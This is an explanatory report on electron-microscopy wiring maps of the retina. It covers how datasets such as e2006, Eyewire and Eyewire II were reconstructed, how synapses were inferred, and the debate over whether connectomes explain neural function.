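# What dense wiring maps of the retina did and did not explain

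## The retina and how its wiring is read from electron micrographs

The retina is a thin sheet of neural tissue at the back of the eye. It turns light into electrical signals, processes them across two layers of synapses (the junctions through which one neuron acts on another) and sends the result to the brain along the optic nerve. A wiring diagram, or connectome, lists neurons and the synapses between them. Since 2011, several groups have used electron microscopes to make connectomes of pieces of mammalian retina. They aim for dense reconstruction, which means tracing all the neurons in a volume instead of a chosen few. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mammalian retina. The retina suits this method because experimenters can control its input, its output leaves through a single class of cell, and physiologists have recorded from its neurons for decades, so researchers can compare predictions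 from the wiring with what the cells do.

### From photoreceptor to ganglion cell

Light acts first on the photoreceptors: rods, which serve vision in dim light, and cones, which serve daylight and colour vision. Photoreceptors release the transmitter glutamate continuously in darkness and release less of it when light falls on them (Ichinose and Habib, 2022, *On and off signaling pathways in the retina and the visual system*). Bipolar cells receive this signal in the outer plexiform layer, the first of the two synaptic layers, and carry it to the second, the inner plexiform layer.

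At this first synapse the signal splits in two. OFF bipolar cells have receptors that excite the cell when glutamate binds, so they depolarise (become electrically more active) in the dark, as the photoreceptors do. ON bipolar cells have a different receptor, mGluR6, which acts through a chain of messenger molecules to keep an ion channel shut while glutamate is present. Light reduces the supply of glutamate, so the channel opens and the ON cell depolarises. Because the receptor determines how a bipolar cell responds, knowing that a cone connects to the cell is not enough to tell whether glutamate excites or inhibits it.

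Bipolar cells pass their signals to ganglion cells, the output neurons, whose axons form the optic nerve and reach more than 50 areas of the mouse brain (Kerschensteiner, 2022, *Feature Detection by Retinal Ganglion Cells*). Two classes of interneuron modify the signal on the way. Horizontal cells work in the outer plexiform layer, where they collect signals from many photoreceptors and feed inhibition back, so light around a spot weakens the response to the spot. Amacrine cells, most of which are inhibitory, work in the inner plexiform layer, where they act on the output terminals of bipolar cells, on ganglion cells and on one another.

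Depth within the inner plexiform layer is the anatomist's first clue to what a cell responds to. Kerschensteiner divides the layer into ten sublayers, with OFF bipolar cells ending in the outer four, nearest the photoreceptors, and ON bipolar cells in the inner six. The review *Building Blocks of Temporal Filters in Retinal Synapses* describes a rough arrangement in which bipolar cells that end at similar depths tend to have similar response kinetics. A ganglion cell can receive input only where its dendrites lie. If they spread in the outer sublayers, the cell probably responds when light dims, and if they spread in both parts, it probably responds to both brightening and dimming.

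Retinal neurons of the same type share a shape, a pattern of connections, a profile of active genes and a characteristic response. In the mouse, Kerschensteiner counts three types of photoreceptor, one of horizontal cell, 15 of bipolar cell, 63 of amacrine cell and more than 40 of ganglion cell. The numbers differ between species and between parts of the retina. In *Connectome of a human foveal retina*, Kim, Packer and colleagues (2025) examined a small volume from the human fovea, the central region that gives the sharpest vision, and assigned over 95% of its ganglion cells to just three pathways.

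Cells of one type usually keep a fairly even distance from each other, so that every part of the image reaches at least one of them. Anatomists call this arrangement a mosaic and use it to check how cells have been classified. Two neighbouring cells assigned to the same type may belong to different types, and a gap in the pattern suggests that someone missed or mislabelled a cell. In *Eyewire II*, a large reconstruction of mouse retina, Ströh, Ebert and colleagues (2026) sorted about 42,000 candidate bipolar cells by the shape and depth of their axon terminals and recovered all 15 known types. Types with larger terminals had a greater distance between nearest neighbours (a correlation of 0.97 across the 15 types), as expected if each type tiles the retina. The check is not entirely independent, because experts had also used the mosaics to remove obvious misfits before they trained the final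 classifier.

### Direction selectivity and the starburst cell

Much of the debate about retinal wiring concerns ganglion cells that respond to the direction of motion. Barlow and Levick (1965) described cells in the rabbit that fire vigorously when an object moves in one direction through their receptive field (the patch of the visual scene that affects the cell), and fire little or not at all when it moves the opposite way. They called the first direction preferred and the second null. The preferred direction differs from cell to cell, so a group of these cells signals which way something is moving. Gollisch and Meister (2010) point out that movement across a tenth of the receptive field is enough to produce the effect, and that the cell discards much other information in the process, since for some directions of motion it stays silent whatever the moving object looks like.

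Kerschensteiner estimates that about a fifth of the mouse retina's output signals the direction of motion. Four types of ON-OFF ganglion cell, each with its own preferred direction, respond to both bright and dark edges over a wide range of speeds. A separate group of ON types responds only to brightening and works best for slow motion.

The inhibition that shapes these responses comes from the starburst cell, an amacrine cell whose dendrites radiate from the cell body in all directions. It has no separate axon. Its dendrites both receive input and release transmitter, with the release sites towards the tips. The news report *Seeing in motion* describes how Euler, Detwiler and Denk measured calcium inside single dendrites while a stimulus moved across them. The calcium signal depended on the direction of motion, but the voltage they recorded did not. Each dendrite responds best to motion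 from the cell body towards its tip.

A starburst cell's left-pointing dendrites therefore detect leftward motion and its right-pointing dendrites detect rightward motion, but the cell as a whole has no preferred direction. A wiring diagram that records only which cells connect would treat all these dendrites as one unit. To infer function, the diagram must also show where on the cell each connection is made. This location proved decisive for the starburst cell's inhibition of direction-selective ganglion cells.

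### From a block of tissue to a set of cells

Neurites, the thin branches of neurons, are packed so tightly in the plexiform layers that an ordinary light microscope cannot separate them all. An electron microscope can, if the tissue contains something for the electrons to strike. Ströh and colleagues fixed their retina with aldehydes and then soaked it in compounds of osmium, uranium and lead. These heavy metals bind to membranes and proteins, making them stand out in the images. Researchers deliberately left the contents of the cells unstained in some earlier mouse datasets, so nobody can now identify synapses in them with confidence.

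Ströh and colleagues then embedded the tissue in resin, cut it into sections 40 to 45 nanometres thick, collected the sections on tape and imaged them one at a time. They imaged each section as a 17 by 17 grid of overlapping pictures, which software stitched together and aligned with the sections above and below. The main alternative is block-face imaging, in which the microscope images the exposed face of the block, a blade or an ion beam removes a thin layer, and the process repeats. Guder, Scheungrab and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Horizontal cell connectivity in the anchovy retina*. Both methods are forms of serial electron microscopy and produce a stack of images in which a neurite appears as a spot that shifts slightly from one image to the next.

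People or software must then follow the spots through the stack. In segmentation, software divides the stack into pieces that should each belong to one cell. The neural network in *Eyewire II* was trained on hand-labelled volumes to estimate how likely neighbouring voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels) are to lie inside the same cell. A second algorithm joined voxels with high estimates into larger and larger pieces. Segmentation can wrongly fuse two cells (a merge error), which assigns one cell's synapses to the other, or cut off a branch (a split error), which loses the synapses on it. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, and Ströh and colleagues accepted more splits to have fewer merges.

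People correct these errors by proofreading. In *Eyewire II*, the median bipolar cell needed no edits and took two minutes to check, while the median ganglion cell needed 41 edits and took 39 minutes. Large cells take more work because the software can fail in more places.

For many purposes researchers then reduce each cell to a skeleton, a branching line that runs through the middle of its neurites. The skeleton records the neurites' lengths, branch points and depth along their length, but not their surface. A person can also trace a skeleton directly, which is quicker than a full reconstruction. Guder and colleagues fully reconstructed two horizontal-cell axons and traced the others as skeletons. Since retinal tissue is never quite flat, Ströh and colleagues corrected the depths computationally, using the two thin sheets formed by ON and OFF starburst dendrites as reference levels.

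### Finding the connections

A wiring diagram requires identifying the connections between cells as well as tracing the cells. There are several kinds of connection, and some are easier to see in electron micrographs than others.

Photoreceptors and bipolar cells transmit at ribbon synapses, named for a dense, plate-like structure that holds vesicles (packets of transmitter) close to the release site. Most amacrine cells use conventional synapses, where the main visible sign is a cloud of vesicles against the membrane. Kim and colleagues compared their software's output with connections they had marked by hand. For the ribbons of six bipolar cells, precision (the share of detected synapses that were real) was 93.5% and sensitivity (the share of real synapses that were detected) was 99.7%. For identifying the receiving cell, the figures were 89.0% and 93.7%. For the conventional synapses of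 two amacrine cells, the software found 87.5% of the vesicle clouds but made more false detections, and overall accuracy fell to 76.0%. Although two cells are a small sample, these figures suggest that an automatically produced retinal diagram is more reliable for excitation, which mostly passes through ribbons, than for inhibition.

Gap junctions, channels that pass current directly between cells without a transmitter, are even harder to see. Kim and colleagues mapped 1,141 of the dark, thickened contacts where cones couple to each other, and Guder and colleagues saw gap junctions between horizontal cells of the same type, but gap junctions are not visible in *Eyewire II*. Missing them can matter a great deal for particular cells. In *Electrical synapses convey orientation selectivity in the mouse retina*, Nath and Schwartz (2017) describe a ganglion cell whose selectivity for stimulus orientation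 comes from gap junctions, not chemical synapses.

When the stain hides synapses completely, researchers use contact area, the area of membrane over which two cells touch, as a proxy for synaptic connection. It is an imperfect proxy because cells can touch without communicating.

Either method produces a matrix. Suppose a small volume contains two bipolar cells of the same type (B1 and B2), an amacrine cell (A) and a ganglion cell (G). Each row lists the synapses a cell makes, and each column lists the synapses a cell receives.

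| From / to | B1 | B2 | A | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is empty because the ganglion cell's output goes to the brain. A table of thousands of cells would be unreadable, so researchers usually group the cells by type and add up the entries.

| From / to | Bipolar | Amacrine | Ganglion |
|---|---|---|---|
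| Bipolar | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Amacrine | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Ganglion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smaller table is easier to use and less prone to chance, because an error in one cell counts for less, but it hides differences between individual cells. The 12 synapses from bipolar to ganglion cells average six per bipolar cell, which is not the count for either B1 or B2. If B1 lies to the left of the ganglion cell and B2 to the right, the input is lopsided, which might make the ganglion cell sensitive to direction. Neither table shows whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory, or how strong one synapse is. Estimating either requires knowledge about the cell types.

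A table of contact areas would contain even less information. B1 touches A exactly as much as A touches B1, so the table would be symmetric and could not distinguish the three synapses in one direction from the four in the other. Such two-way connections do occur in the retina. In a small test region where Ströh and colleagues marked synapses by hand, rod bipolar cells sent most of their output to an amacrine cell type called A17 and received most of their inhibition from it.

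A still cheaper estimate dispenses with contacts and uses only the shapes of the cells. Peters' rule, which takes its name from the anatomist Alan Peters, is the assumption that neurites which share a space connect in proportion to their overlap:

expected synapses from cell *i* to cell *j* = *k* × overlap of *i*'s output branches with *j*'s dendrites,

where *k* is the same for every pair of cells. If B1 and B2 overlapped equally with the ganglion cell, the rule would predict equal numbers, six and six in the example. The observed ten and two would then be evidence that the ganglion cell's partners are not simply whatever lies within reach. The rule is useful in both roles, as a stand-in when nobody has images of the synapses and as a baseline against which to look for selective wiring when somebody has.

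### Three questions about function

Researchers learn what the cells do by recording from them with electrodes or fluorescent indicators. Calcium imaging measures the calcium concentration inside a cell body or a stretch of dendrite, which usually rises when that part of the cell becomes active. Glutamate imaging measures the glutamate that reaches a cell, which in the inner retina comes mostly from bipolar cells. In *Task-specific regional circuit adaptations in distinct mouse retinal ganglion cells* (2025), Oesterle, Ran and colleagues used both methods on one type of ganglion cell, so they could compare the input to its dendrites with the signals inside them. Ströh and colleagues recorded calcium responses from almost 400 cells before fixing the tissue, so they could match responses to reconstructed cell shapes in the same retina.

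A claim that wiring "explains" a cell's function may mean that it explains what the cell responds to, how the response arises, or what the response is for. Direction selectivity shows how much these explanations can differ.

Barlow and Levick answered the first of these questions for their cells with an electrode and a moving stimulus. They needed no wiring diagram.

The mechanism took much longer to work out, and there are still several candidates for the starburst dendrite. In *A Dendrite-Autonomous Mechanism for Direction Selectivity in Retinal Starburst Amacrine Cells*, Hausselt, Euler and colleagues (2007) recorded the voltage at the cell body while rings of light expanded or contracted around it. A frequency analysis showed larger components for expanding rings, which move outwards along every dendrite at once. The difference survived drugs that block the receptors for GABA and glycine,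 the two main inhibitory transmitters, so inhibition from neighbouring cells did not seem essential. They attributed the effect to voltage-gated channels, which open or close according to the voltage across the membrane. Kerschensteiner later listed these channels as one contributor among several, along with the passive electrical properties of the dendrite, the placement of excitatory and inhibitory inputs, a change in the speed of excitation with distance from the cell body, and inhibition between starburst cells. A wiring diagram can show where inputs sit and whether starburst cells contact each other, but it contains no direct measurement of the channels or the speed of excitation.

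Evidence for the purpose of direction selectivity comes from animals that have lost it. The optokinetic reflex, which keeps the image steady by moving the eyes to follow a slowly drifting scene, disappears when experimenters destroy the starburst cells. In *Activity-dependent development of synaptic circuits mediates direction selectivity in an axis-specific manner*, Bistrong, Somaiya and colleagues (2025) studied mutant mice that lack direction selectivity for horizontal motion only. These mice had lost the horizontal reflex but kept the vertical one, which is good evidence that the eye movements depend on direction-selective signals.

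*Predation without direction selectivity* (2024) reports that adult mice hunted as successfully as before, and with the same strategies, after direction selectivity was removed from their retinas. The removal abolished the optokinetic reflex. It also abolished direction selectivity in a group of neurons that mice rely on to catch prey, in a midbrain area called the superior colliculus, which showed that these neurons get their selectivity from the retina. It had seemed reasonable that they use it to track insects, though Kerschensteiner noted in 2022 that nobody had tested this.

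## The reconstructions, the Eyewire volunteers and what is still missing

The piece of retina used to make a wiring diagram limits how much the diagram can help explain a mechanism. The piece may be too small to contain a whole ganglion cell, its stain may not show the synapses, or nobody may have recorded the cells' activity before fixing the tissue. Five volumes, from mice, a rabbit and a human, differ widely on these points.

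| Volume | Tissue | Area of retina | Neurons traced | Synapses visible? | Light responses recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2198 (Eyewire) | Mouse | About 0.1 mm² | Include about 400 ganglion cells, 195 OFF bipolar axons and 79 OFF starburst cells | No | Yes, to a moving bar |
| e2006 | Mouse | 0.009 mm² | 950 | No | No |
| RC1 | Rabbit | 0.05 mm² | About 280 bipolar, 300 amacrine and 20 ganglion cells | Yes, and most gap junctions | No, only a chemical marker of activity |
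| Eyewire II | Mouse | Nearly 1 mm² | More than 25,000 of about 100,000 | Yes | Yes, to several stimuli, in almost 400 cells |
| HFseg1 | Human fovea | 0.03 mm² | About 2,100, plus the terminals of 337 photoreceptors | Yes | No |

The area for e2198 is an inference. Ströh and colleagues give a range of 0.05 to 0.1 mm² for the largest older volumes, which they say include e2198, e2006 and RC1. RC1 is a column 0.25 mm across, so its area is about 0.05 mm². The published dimensions of e2006 put it well below the range, so the upper figure presumably belongs to e2198.

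### A map of 950 neurons traced by students

Helmstaedter, Briggman and colleagues (2013), in *Connectomic reconstruction of the inner plexiform layer in the mouse retina*, set out to trace every neuron in e2006, a block measuring 114 by 80 micrometres across the retina. Neither segmentation software nor manual skeleton tracing was good enough alone. The software followed the local shape of neurites well, but even with a few per cent of voxels wrong it broke each cell into many pieces. People could follow a cell over long distances as a skeleton, but skeletons don't show where two cells touch. Drawing every surface by hand would have cost about $10 million.

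They used the skeletons to assemble the pieces, grouping all the segments that a cell's skeleton ran through, typically several hundred, into one cell. They estimate that this step assigned about 3% of the volume to the wrong cell.

The laboratory recruited more than 224 students locally and trained them to draw the skeletons. On average, six students independently traced each ganglion cell and four traced each bipolar or amacrine cell. Software then merged the tracings by vote. The work took over 20,000 hours, or roughly 18 hours for each of the 1,123 cells reconstructed, 173 of which were glia (non-neuronal support cells). An estimated nine errors still remained per ganglion cell, 12 per amacrine cell and six per bipolar cell. Helmstaedter and colleagues expect most of these to lie far out on the branches, where a mistake affects few connections.

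"Connectomic reconstruction of the inner plexiform layer in the mouse retina" describes its tracing as crowd-sourced, which can cause confusion with Eyewire, a separate project. Students drew skeletons of the cells in e2006 with a program called KNOSSOS. Eyewire's players coloured in cells in e2198, a dataset from a different retina.

After the cells were assembled, software searched for every place where two of them touched and found 579,724 contacts. Only a few of these were checked. The software had found all 16 contacts that inspection by eye identified between one ganglion cell and one amacrine cell. Of 20 randomly chosen contacts on the same ganglion cell, one was false, because of a speck of debris.

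### From contact to synapse

Since synapses are largely invisible in e2006, Helmstaedter and colleagues turned to a second piece of retina, with a conventional stain, to estimate how many of the contacts were synaptic. They measured 30 contacts with a synapse and 63 without, fitted a curve to the sizes in each group and calculated, for each contact area *a*:

probability of a synapse = synaptic contacts of area *a* ÷ all contacts of area *a*

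Larger contacts were more likely to be synapses. Because a pair of cells may touch in many places, the researchers estimated the chance that the pair connects at all. They simulated each pair of cone bipolar and ganglion cells 1,000 times, deciding at random whether each contact was a synapse, based on the probability for its area. A total contact area of only 0.08 square micrometres gave a 50% chance of at least one synapse, and 1 square micrometre gave 95%.

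These estimates are much better at showing that a connection exists than at showing how strong it is. For example, 38 bipolar cells of one group touched three ganglion cells of one type at 1,358 places. The simulation gave a median of 483 synapses, about one for every three contacts, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 278 to 705. The cells are very likely connected, but the number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of about two and a half. That range also assumes that the fitted curves, which are based on 93 contacts, are correct. Some of the non-synaptic contacts in that sample were found by looking for one near each synapse, so the proportion of synapses in the sample may differ from the proportion in the tissue.

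The calibration applies to bipolar cells contacting ganglion cells. Helmstaedter and colleagues had no equivalent curve for contacts between amacrine cells, which are mostly inhibitory and can run in either direction. The only inference that holds for every chemical synapse is that cells that never touch do not connect.

In *Exploring the retinal connectome*, Anderson, Jones and colleagues (2011) had argued for a stricter standard. In the rabbit volume RC1, they found many neurites lying side by side with no synapse between them, and concluded that wiring can be mapped only from images in which the synapses themselves are visible. Synapses were visible in RC1, which had a resolution of about 2 nanometres, compared with 16.5 by 16.5 by 25 nanometres in e2006. The simulation suggests that large contact areas are an adequate guide to which bipolar types supply a ganglion cell, but the objection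 to inferring synapses from contact still holds for inhibitory wiring.

Another advantage of RC1 is that Anderson and colleagues could identify the likely transmitter of individual amacrine cells, because they set aside every 30th section for antibodies against GABA, glycine and other small molecules. They also tried to record activity chemically by injecting a compound called AGB into the eye of the anaesthetised rabbit and showing the animal flickering light for 90 minutes. AGB enters cells through channels that open when the cell is excited, so its concentration indicates how strongly the flicker drove each cell. This gives one value per cell, with no information about timing or responses to other stimuli.

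### What the student map showed about anatomy

Among 459 nearly complete bipolar cells, Helmstaedter and colleagues found seven that matched none of the ten known types, and named them XBCs. Their axons spread widely in a very thin sheet at the same average depth as those of type 5, while their dendrites, which collect the input, are compact. Large genetic screens had not revealed the type, and tracing a chosen few cells could easily have missed one this rare. Ströh and colleagues include it in their 15 types.

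Type 5 had too many cells to be one type, but their shapes did not separate them, so Helmstaedter and colleagues tried sorting them by how much each cell touched two types of ganglion cell, gc31-56 and gc36-51 (named for the depths, as percentages of the inner plexiform layer, between which the middle half of their dendrites lies). The 22 cells that preferentially touched gc31-56, called 5A, covered the retina with little overlap, as cells of a single type should. A second group of 37, called 5R, still overlapped heavily and was probably a mixture of types. The method could not place another ten cells because they lay outside the region where the dendrites of both ganglion cell types were available.

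This was good evidence that connections can distinguish cells that look alike, but the test was imperfect because the researchers moved one borderline cell out of 5A to avoid an overlap. The suspicion about 5R was correct. Ströh and colleagues distinguish three kinds of type 5 cell, two of which have significantly more synaptic ribbons than the third.

The OFF bipolar cells were harder to classify. Helmstaedter and colleagues separated several of these types by ranking the cells on one measurement, then assigning them to each type until it reached the share reported in earlier work. Their counts for those types therefore cannot independently confirm the earlier ones. A later study of e2198 also swapped the names of types 1 and 2, so "type 2" in one paper may be type 1 in the other.

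The map also showed clear violations of Peters' rule. XBC axons overlap strongly in depth with the dendrites of two ganglion cells, gc31-56 and gc47-57, but account for only 0.9% and 0.4% of the contact area on these cells. Bipolar cells of types 5A and 5R, at similar depths, account for 7.0% and 12.0%. Type 7 bipolar cells intermingle extensively with the ON-OFF direction-selective ganglion cells but provide only 1.1% of their contact area, compared with 5.1% for nearby starburst cells. Uncertainty about which contacts are synaptic does not weaken these figures, because they measure contact, and a cell that barely touches another cannot have many synapses on it.

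Helmstaedter and colleagues then predicted the responses of some ganglion cells that nobody had recorded in this tissue. The dendrites of every ganglion cell and many amacrine cells extended beyond the block, so they could not be traced in full, and the largest types were probably missing altogether.

### The Eyewire game

Starburst dendrites extend about 150 micrometres from the cell body, too far to fit in e2006. Kim, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina*, therefore used e2198, which is large enough to hold whole starburst cells. Its makers had also identified direction-selective ganglion cells by calcium imaging before preparing the tissue for electron microscopy, as the review *New insights into retinal circuits through EM connectomics* describes. A small paid team and players of Eyewire, an online game that opened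 to the public in December 2012, traced the cells for the 2014 study.

Before anyone plays, a neural network segments the images into small clumps of voxels called supervoxels. A player receives a cube of tissue, 256 voxels on each side, in which part of one neuron, the seed, is already coloured. The player moves a flat slice through the cube and clicks wherever the neuron continues. Each click colours one supervoxel, and a three-dimensional view shows the branch as it grows. The aim is to colour all of the neuron that lies within the cube and no part of any other neuron.

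Nobody knows the right answer in advance, so Eyewire gives the same cube and seed to several people, typically five to ten, and awards high scores to those who colour what the others coloured. It then combines their work by a vote on each supervoxel, giving less weight to players whose past work was less accurate. In a test on one ganglion cell, with 5,881 players, the combined version was much more accurate than any individual's.

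Next, a program called the spawner checks the agreed version for branches that leave the cube. At each exit it creates a new cube, with the end of the branch as its seed, and adds it to the queue. Tracing a neuron this way takes thousands of cubes, so a player sees only a fragment at a time.

Eyewire rewarded players for agreeing with each other, which works only when most of them are right. Starburst cells have dendrites so thin that they sometimes seem to end where they actually continue, and beginners tend to stop tracing too early. If most of the players given a cube make this mistake, they outvote the one who found the continuation and earn better scores. To limit such errors, Eyewire required new players to complete training cubes that an expert had already coloured, and only those who passed a further set of tests could work on starburst cells. Players could also inspect the whole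 neuron and report branches that looked wrong. Laboratory staff could overrule the vote using an account named GrimReaper, and they had to correct 8% of the starburst cubes.

Over 100,000 people from more than 130 countries had registered with Eyewire by the time of the 2014 paper, most of them without formal training in neuroscience. But the 100 most active players had completed about half of all the cubes. Players' accuracy improved over hundreds of cubes, which took tens of hours, so much of Eyewire's output came from people who had become skilled at the task. Kim, Greene and colleagues rejected the idea that a crowd can replace experts.

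Paid staff did much of the tracing for that paper, which proposed that slow and fast bipolar cells contact starburst dendrites at different distances from the cell body. About half a dozen part-time workers, each with 40 to 50 hours of training, used a more elaborate version of the software and blocks about 100 times larger than the players' cubes. Staff worked on 59 of the 79 starburst cells and players on 29, including nine that both groups worked on. Staff traced all 195 bipolar axons, which were so irregular and poorly stained that even experts could not follow them accurately within a small cube.

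Volunteers contributed more to the work on ganglion cells. Kim, Mu and colleagues (2016) classified roughly 400 ganglion cells from e2198 in *Neuronal diversity in structure and function* and listed the Eyewire players among the authors. Researchers kept reusing the reconstructions long afterwards. For *Special nuclear layer contacts between starburst amacrine cells in the mouse retina*, players traced cells under staff supervision, and the results are available in an online Eyewire museum.

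### Less labour for each cell

Thousands of volunteers took about a year to trace those 400 ganglion cells. Ströh and colleagues estimate that each cell required around 9,250 proofreading actions. In Eyewire II, whose preprint appeared in June 2026, the average ganglion cell needed 55 edits, about 170 times fewer.

They credit better segmentation software, which must explain much of the difference, because tracing in the new volume starts with cells that are almost whole instead of small clumps. But the ratio is not an exact measure of progress in software, because the procedures also differed. Eyewire had several people repeat each cube by design, which multiplies the work per cell. In e2006, the students needed about 18 hours per cell, including repeated tracings, and their ganglion cells were fragments. The median ganglion cell in Eyewire II took 39 minutes and is usually much more complete.

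As recently as 2018, Marc, Sigulinsky and colleagues reported in *Heterocellular Coupling Between Amacrine Cells and Ganglion Cells* that RC1 had about 1.5 million hand-made annotations, which took seven person-years, and that at least two specialists had checked each one. They saw no benefit in automatic tracing because checking and correcting the result would take up the time it saved. Eyewire II needed so few edits per cell that this argument no longer holds for tracing, although it may still apply to synapses that software detects less reliably.

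The workforce has also become mainly professional. In Eyewire II's first 12 months, the proofreaders were 28 researchers, 72 paid specialists and 11 volunteers. More than 30 laboratories now contribute corrections, cell labels or software.

### The draft map of the human fovea

The cones at the centre of the fovea connect to the rest of the retina through long, slanting axons, so a block cut straight down through the centre would miss the circuits those cones supply. Kim, Packer and colleagues therefore took their block half a millimetre to the side, where cones from nearer the centre make their connections. They cut 3,028 sections and imaged a region of each that ran from the cone axons to the optic nerve fibres. The resulting volume, HFseg1, measures about 180 by 150 micrometres across the retina.

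The foveal block contains 3,008 cells with identified cell bodies, about a fifth of them glia, and roughly 368,000 synapses detected by software. People had made some 37,000 corrections when the preprint appeared in August 2025. The block's area is only about three times that of e2006, but it holds 599 ganglion cells compared with 47, because cells in the fovea are small and densely packed.

Synapse detection was about as accurate at the cones as at the ribbons of the inner retina. For three cones, the software found all of the ribbons marked by hand, and 92.3% of its detections were real. It also matched cones to midget bipolar cells (small cells that usually receive input from a single cone in the fovea) with a precision of 98.7% and a sensitivity of 99.7%. It is still less accurate at detecting the conventional synapses of amacrine cells. All these figures come from a handful of cells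 of familiar types, and accuracy may be lower for less familiar types.

The connections in the map's main pathways, from cones through bipolar cells to ganglion cells, are well tested. Kim, Packer and colleagues followed the output of five cones through these pathways by annotating the ribbon synapses and their partner cells. Some of the apparent differences from monkey retina, including those in the wiring for colour vision, need more caution because a single small block of tissue cannot show how much people vary.

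### How far each map is from complete

More tracing would add little to e2006, because people have already reconstructed nearly everything inside the block. The missing parts are outside the block or are synapses that the stain did not show. The stain did not show synapses in the larger e2198 either, so its connections will remain estimates from contact area, however many more cells people reconstruct.

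Annotators can still improve the RC1 reconstruction because its synapses are visible. *Impact of Retinal Degeneration on Response of ON and OFF Cone Bipolar Cells to Electrical Stimulation* notes that further annotation may change its synapse counts. But the volume starts partway through the layer of bipolar and amacrine cell bodies, so it lacks the synapses between photoreceptors and bipolar cells. It also contains only about 20 ganglion cell bodies.

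HFseg1 is the only one of the five described as a draft connectome of all the neurons in its block, from cone terminals to ganglion cells. It covers about 3% of the fovea, assuming the fovea is a disc 1 mm wide. Twenty-five of its ganglion cells belong to large types that Kim, Packer and colleagues could classify only provisionally until their inputs are examined more closely.

Eyewire II is much larger but less complete. At the time of the preprint, its team had proofread about 90% of the expected ganglion cells, 29% of the amacrine cells and 16% of the bipolar cells. They estimate this to be 35% of the total effort, because they began with the cells that need the most correction. They had imaged 2,064 of about 4,000 sections, and the layer where bipolar cells meet photoreceptors was present only in small patches.

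Eyewire II is already a very good catalogue of cells, but it is not yet a wiring diagram of the whole volume. Software has located about 6.5 million synaptic ribbons, but the cells on the receiving side have not yet been identified automatically, and detection of conventional synapses is still in progress. Both kinds of synapse have been marked and assigned to typed cells only in a region of 14 by 20 micrometres. If the team completes the diagram, it will cover about 6% of one mouse's retina, all from the same quadrant. A few amacrine cells, with branches that span more than a millimetre, will still extend beyond its edge.

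## Three views of what a wiring diagram can settle

Neuroscientists disagree about what these maps explain, and finishing all of them would not end the disagreement. Some regard wiring as the missing link between what neurons do and how they do it. Others think that wiring limits what a circuit can do but does not determine what it actually does. A third group expects a diagram to explain function once researchers combine it with recordings or with an assumption about the circuit's task. This report calls these the missing-link, constraint and combination views.

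A standard simplified equation for the voltage *V* of neuron *i* makes the disagreement more precise:

*C* d*V*ᵢ/d*t* = *I*ᵢ + Σⱼ *n*ᵢⱼ *g*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ (*E*ᵢⱼ − *V*ᵢ)

*C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *I* is the current through the cell's own ion channels. The sum runs over every cell *j* that synapses onto cell *i*. For each of them, *n* is the number of synapses, *g* the strength of one synapse, *s* the amount of transmitter that cell *j* is releasing at that moment, and *E* the voltage towards which the synapse pulls cell *i*, which makes the connection excitatory or inhibitory. (Gap junctions would add another term.)

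A wiring diagram gives the number of synapses, *n*. The cell types often indicate the sign of the connection, but the rest has to come from other sources. In the earlier example, bipolar cell B1 made ten synapses on the ganglion cell and B2 made two. If each of B2's synapses were five times as strong as each of B1's, the two cells would have the same effect.

### Wiring as the missing link

The main premise of the missing-link view is that a neuron's function depends chiefly on its connections. The idea is old. Charles Sherrington inferred from reflexes that signals must cross junctions between neurons, while Santiago Ramón y Cajal worked out the anatomy of the separate cells. Morgan and Lichtman (2017), in *Digital tissue and what it may reveal about the brain*, describe the conclusion that physical connections could underlie neural function as the "grand synthesis" of 20th-century neurobiology.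 Sebastian Seung, whose laboratory developed Eyewire, goes further in his book *Connectome*, writing "You are your connectome". Brette quotes this line to criticise it in *Back from a panel discussion on connectomics*.

Kleinfeld, Bharioke and colleagues wrote in *Large-Scale Automated Histology in the Pursuit of Connectomes* (2011) that explaining how the brain computes "necessitates neuronal connectomes". Three of them, Winfried Denk, Kevin Briggman and Moritz Helmstaedter, set out their reasons more fully in 2012. They reasoned by analogy with molecular biology, where a detailed structure often decides between competing accounts of how a molecule works and can also suggest new ones. They argued that if the network of connections ultimately encodes the brain's algorithms, a map of it should at least allow researchers to choose between models of neural computation.

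This argument also depends on rival models predicting different wiring. Suppose two models explain why a ganglion cell prefers rightward motion. In one, most of the cell's inhibition comes from its right-hand side, so an object moving left triggers the inhibition before reaching the rest of the receptive field. In the other, inhibition arrives equally from both sides and the preference arises within the cell's dendrites. Counting the inhibitory synapses from each side would refute one of the models.

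Helmstaedter also argued that recordings are not enough to test theories of how brains compute. In his statement for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *CNS 2016 Debate* (2016), he said that theorists had proposed a great many such theories, but that functional experiments could unequivocally refute few of them. He thought the missing information might be the wiring. He expected connectomic experiments to be more efficient than recordings at finding computations that are rare but important.

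Seung makes a related case for dense mapping. In the alternative, sparse sampling, researchers test chosen pairs of neurons, often from many animals, and estimate how likely one type is to connect to another. Some theories concern a pattern of connections that these estimates cannot reveal. For example, 100 neurons might fire in sequence because each excites the next. Only 99 of the 9,900 possible one-way connections would exist, or 1%. A random network with 99 connections would give the same 1%, so testing isolated pairs could not tell the two apart, but a map of all 100 cells could.

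These are mostly claims that wiring is necessary. *Progress Towards Mammalian Whole-Brain Cellular Connectomics* makes the same kind of claim, calling it highly improbable that anyone will adequately understand the brain's computations without a complete map. None of this implies that a map would be sufficient. Bernhard Englitz, who defended connectomics in a guest post on Brette's blog, doubted that even its strongest proponents believed the extreme version. He saw the connectome as a solid basis for further work, which would replace many arbitrary assumptions in current models with measured statistics.

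Brette, a sceptic who has debated Helmstaedter, disputes that rival models predict different wiring. In some general theories, a network settles into one of several stable patterns of activity, while in others it produces passing patterns that other neurons read out. Brette argues that either kind of theory could fit very different wiring, as long as the network contains loops. Audience members at the panel replied that a theory that predicts nothing about wiring is hardly scientific. He answered that a single experiment rarely refutes a broad theory, because its supporters can amend it, and that no current theory of brain function fits the existing data anyway. He thinks the field lacks theories, not measurements.

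Other critics also doubt that anatomy is the main gap in knowledge. Douglas and Martin, in *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity”*, say that a century of neuroanatomy has given only limited insight into how circuits work. *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind* criticises plans to map a whole mouse brain for neglecting conceptual work.

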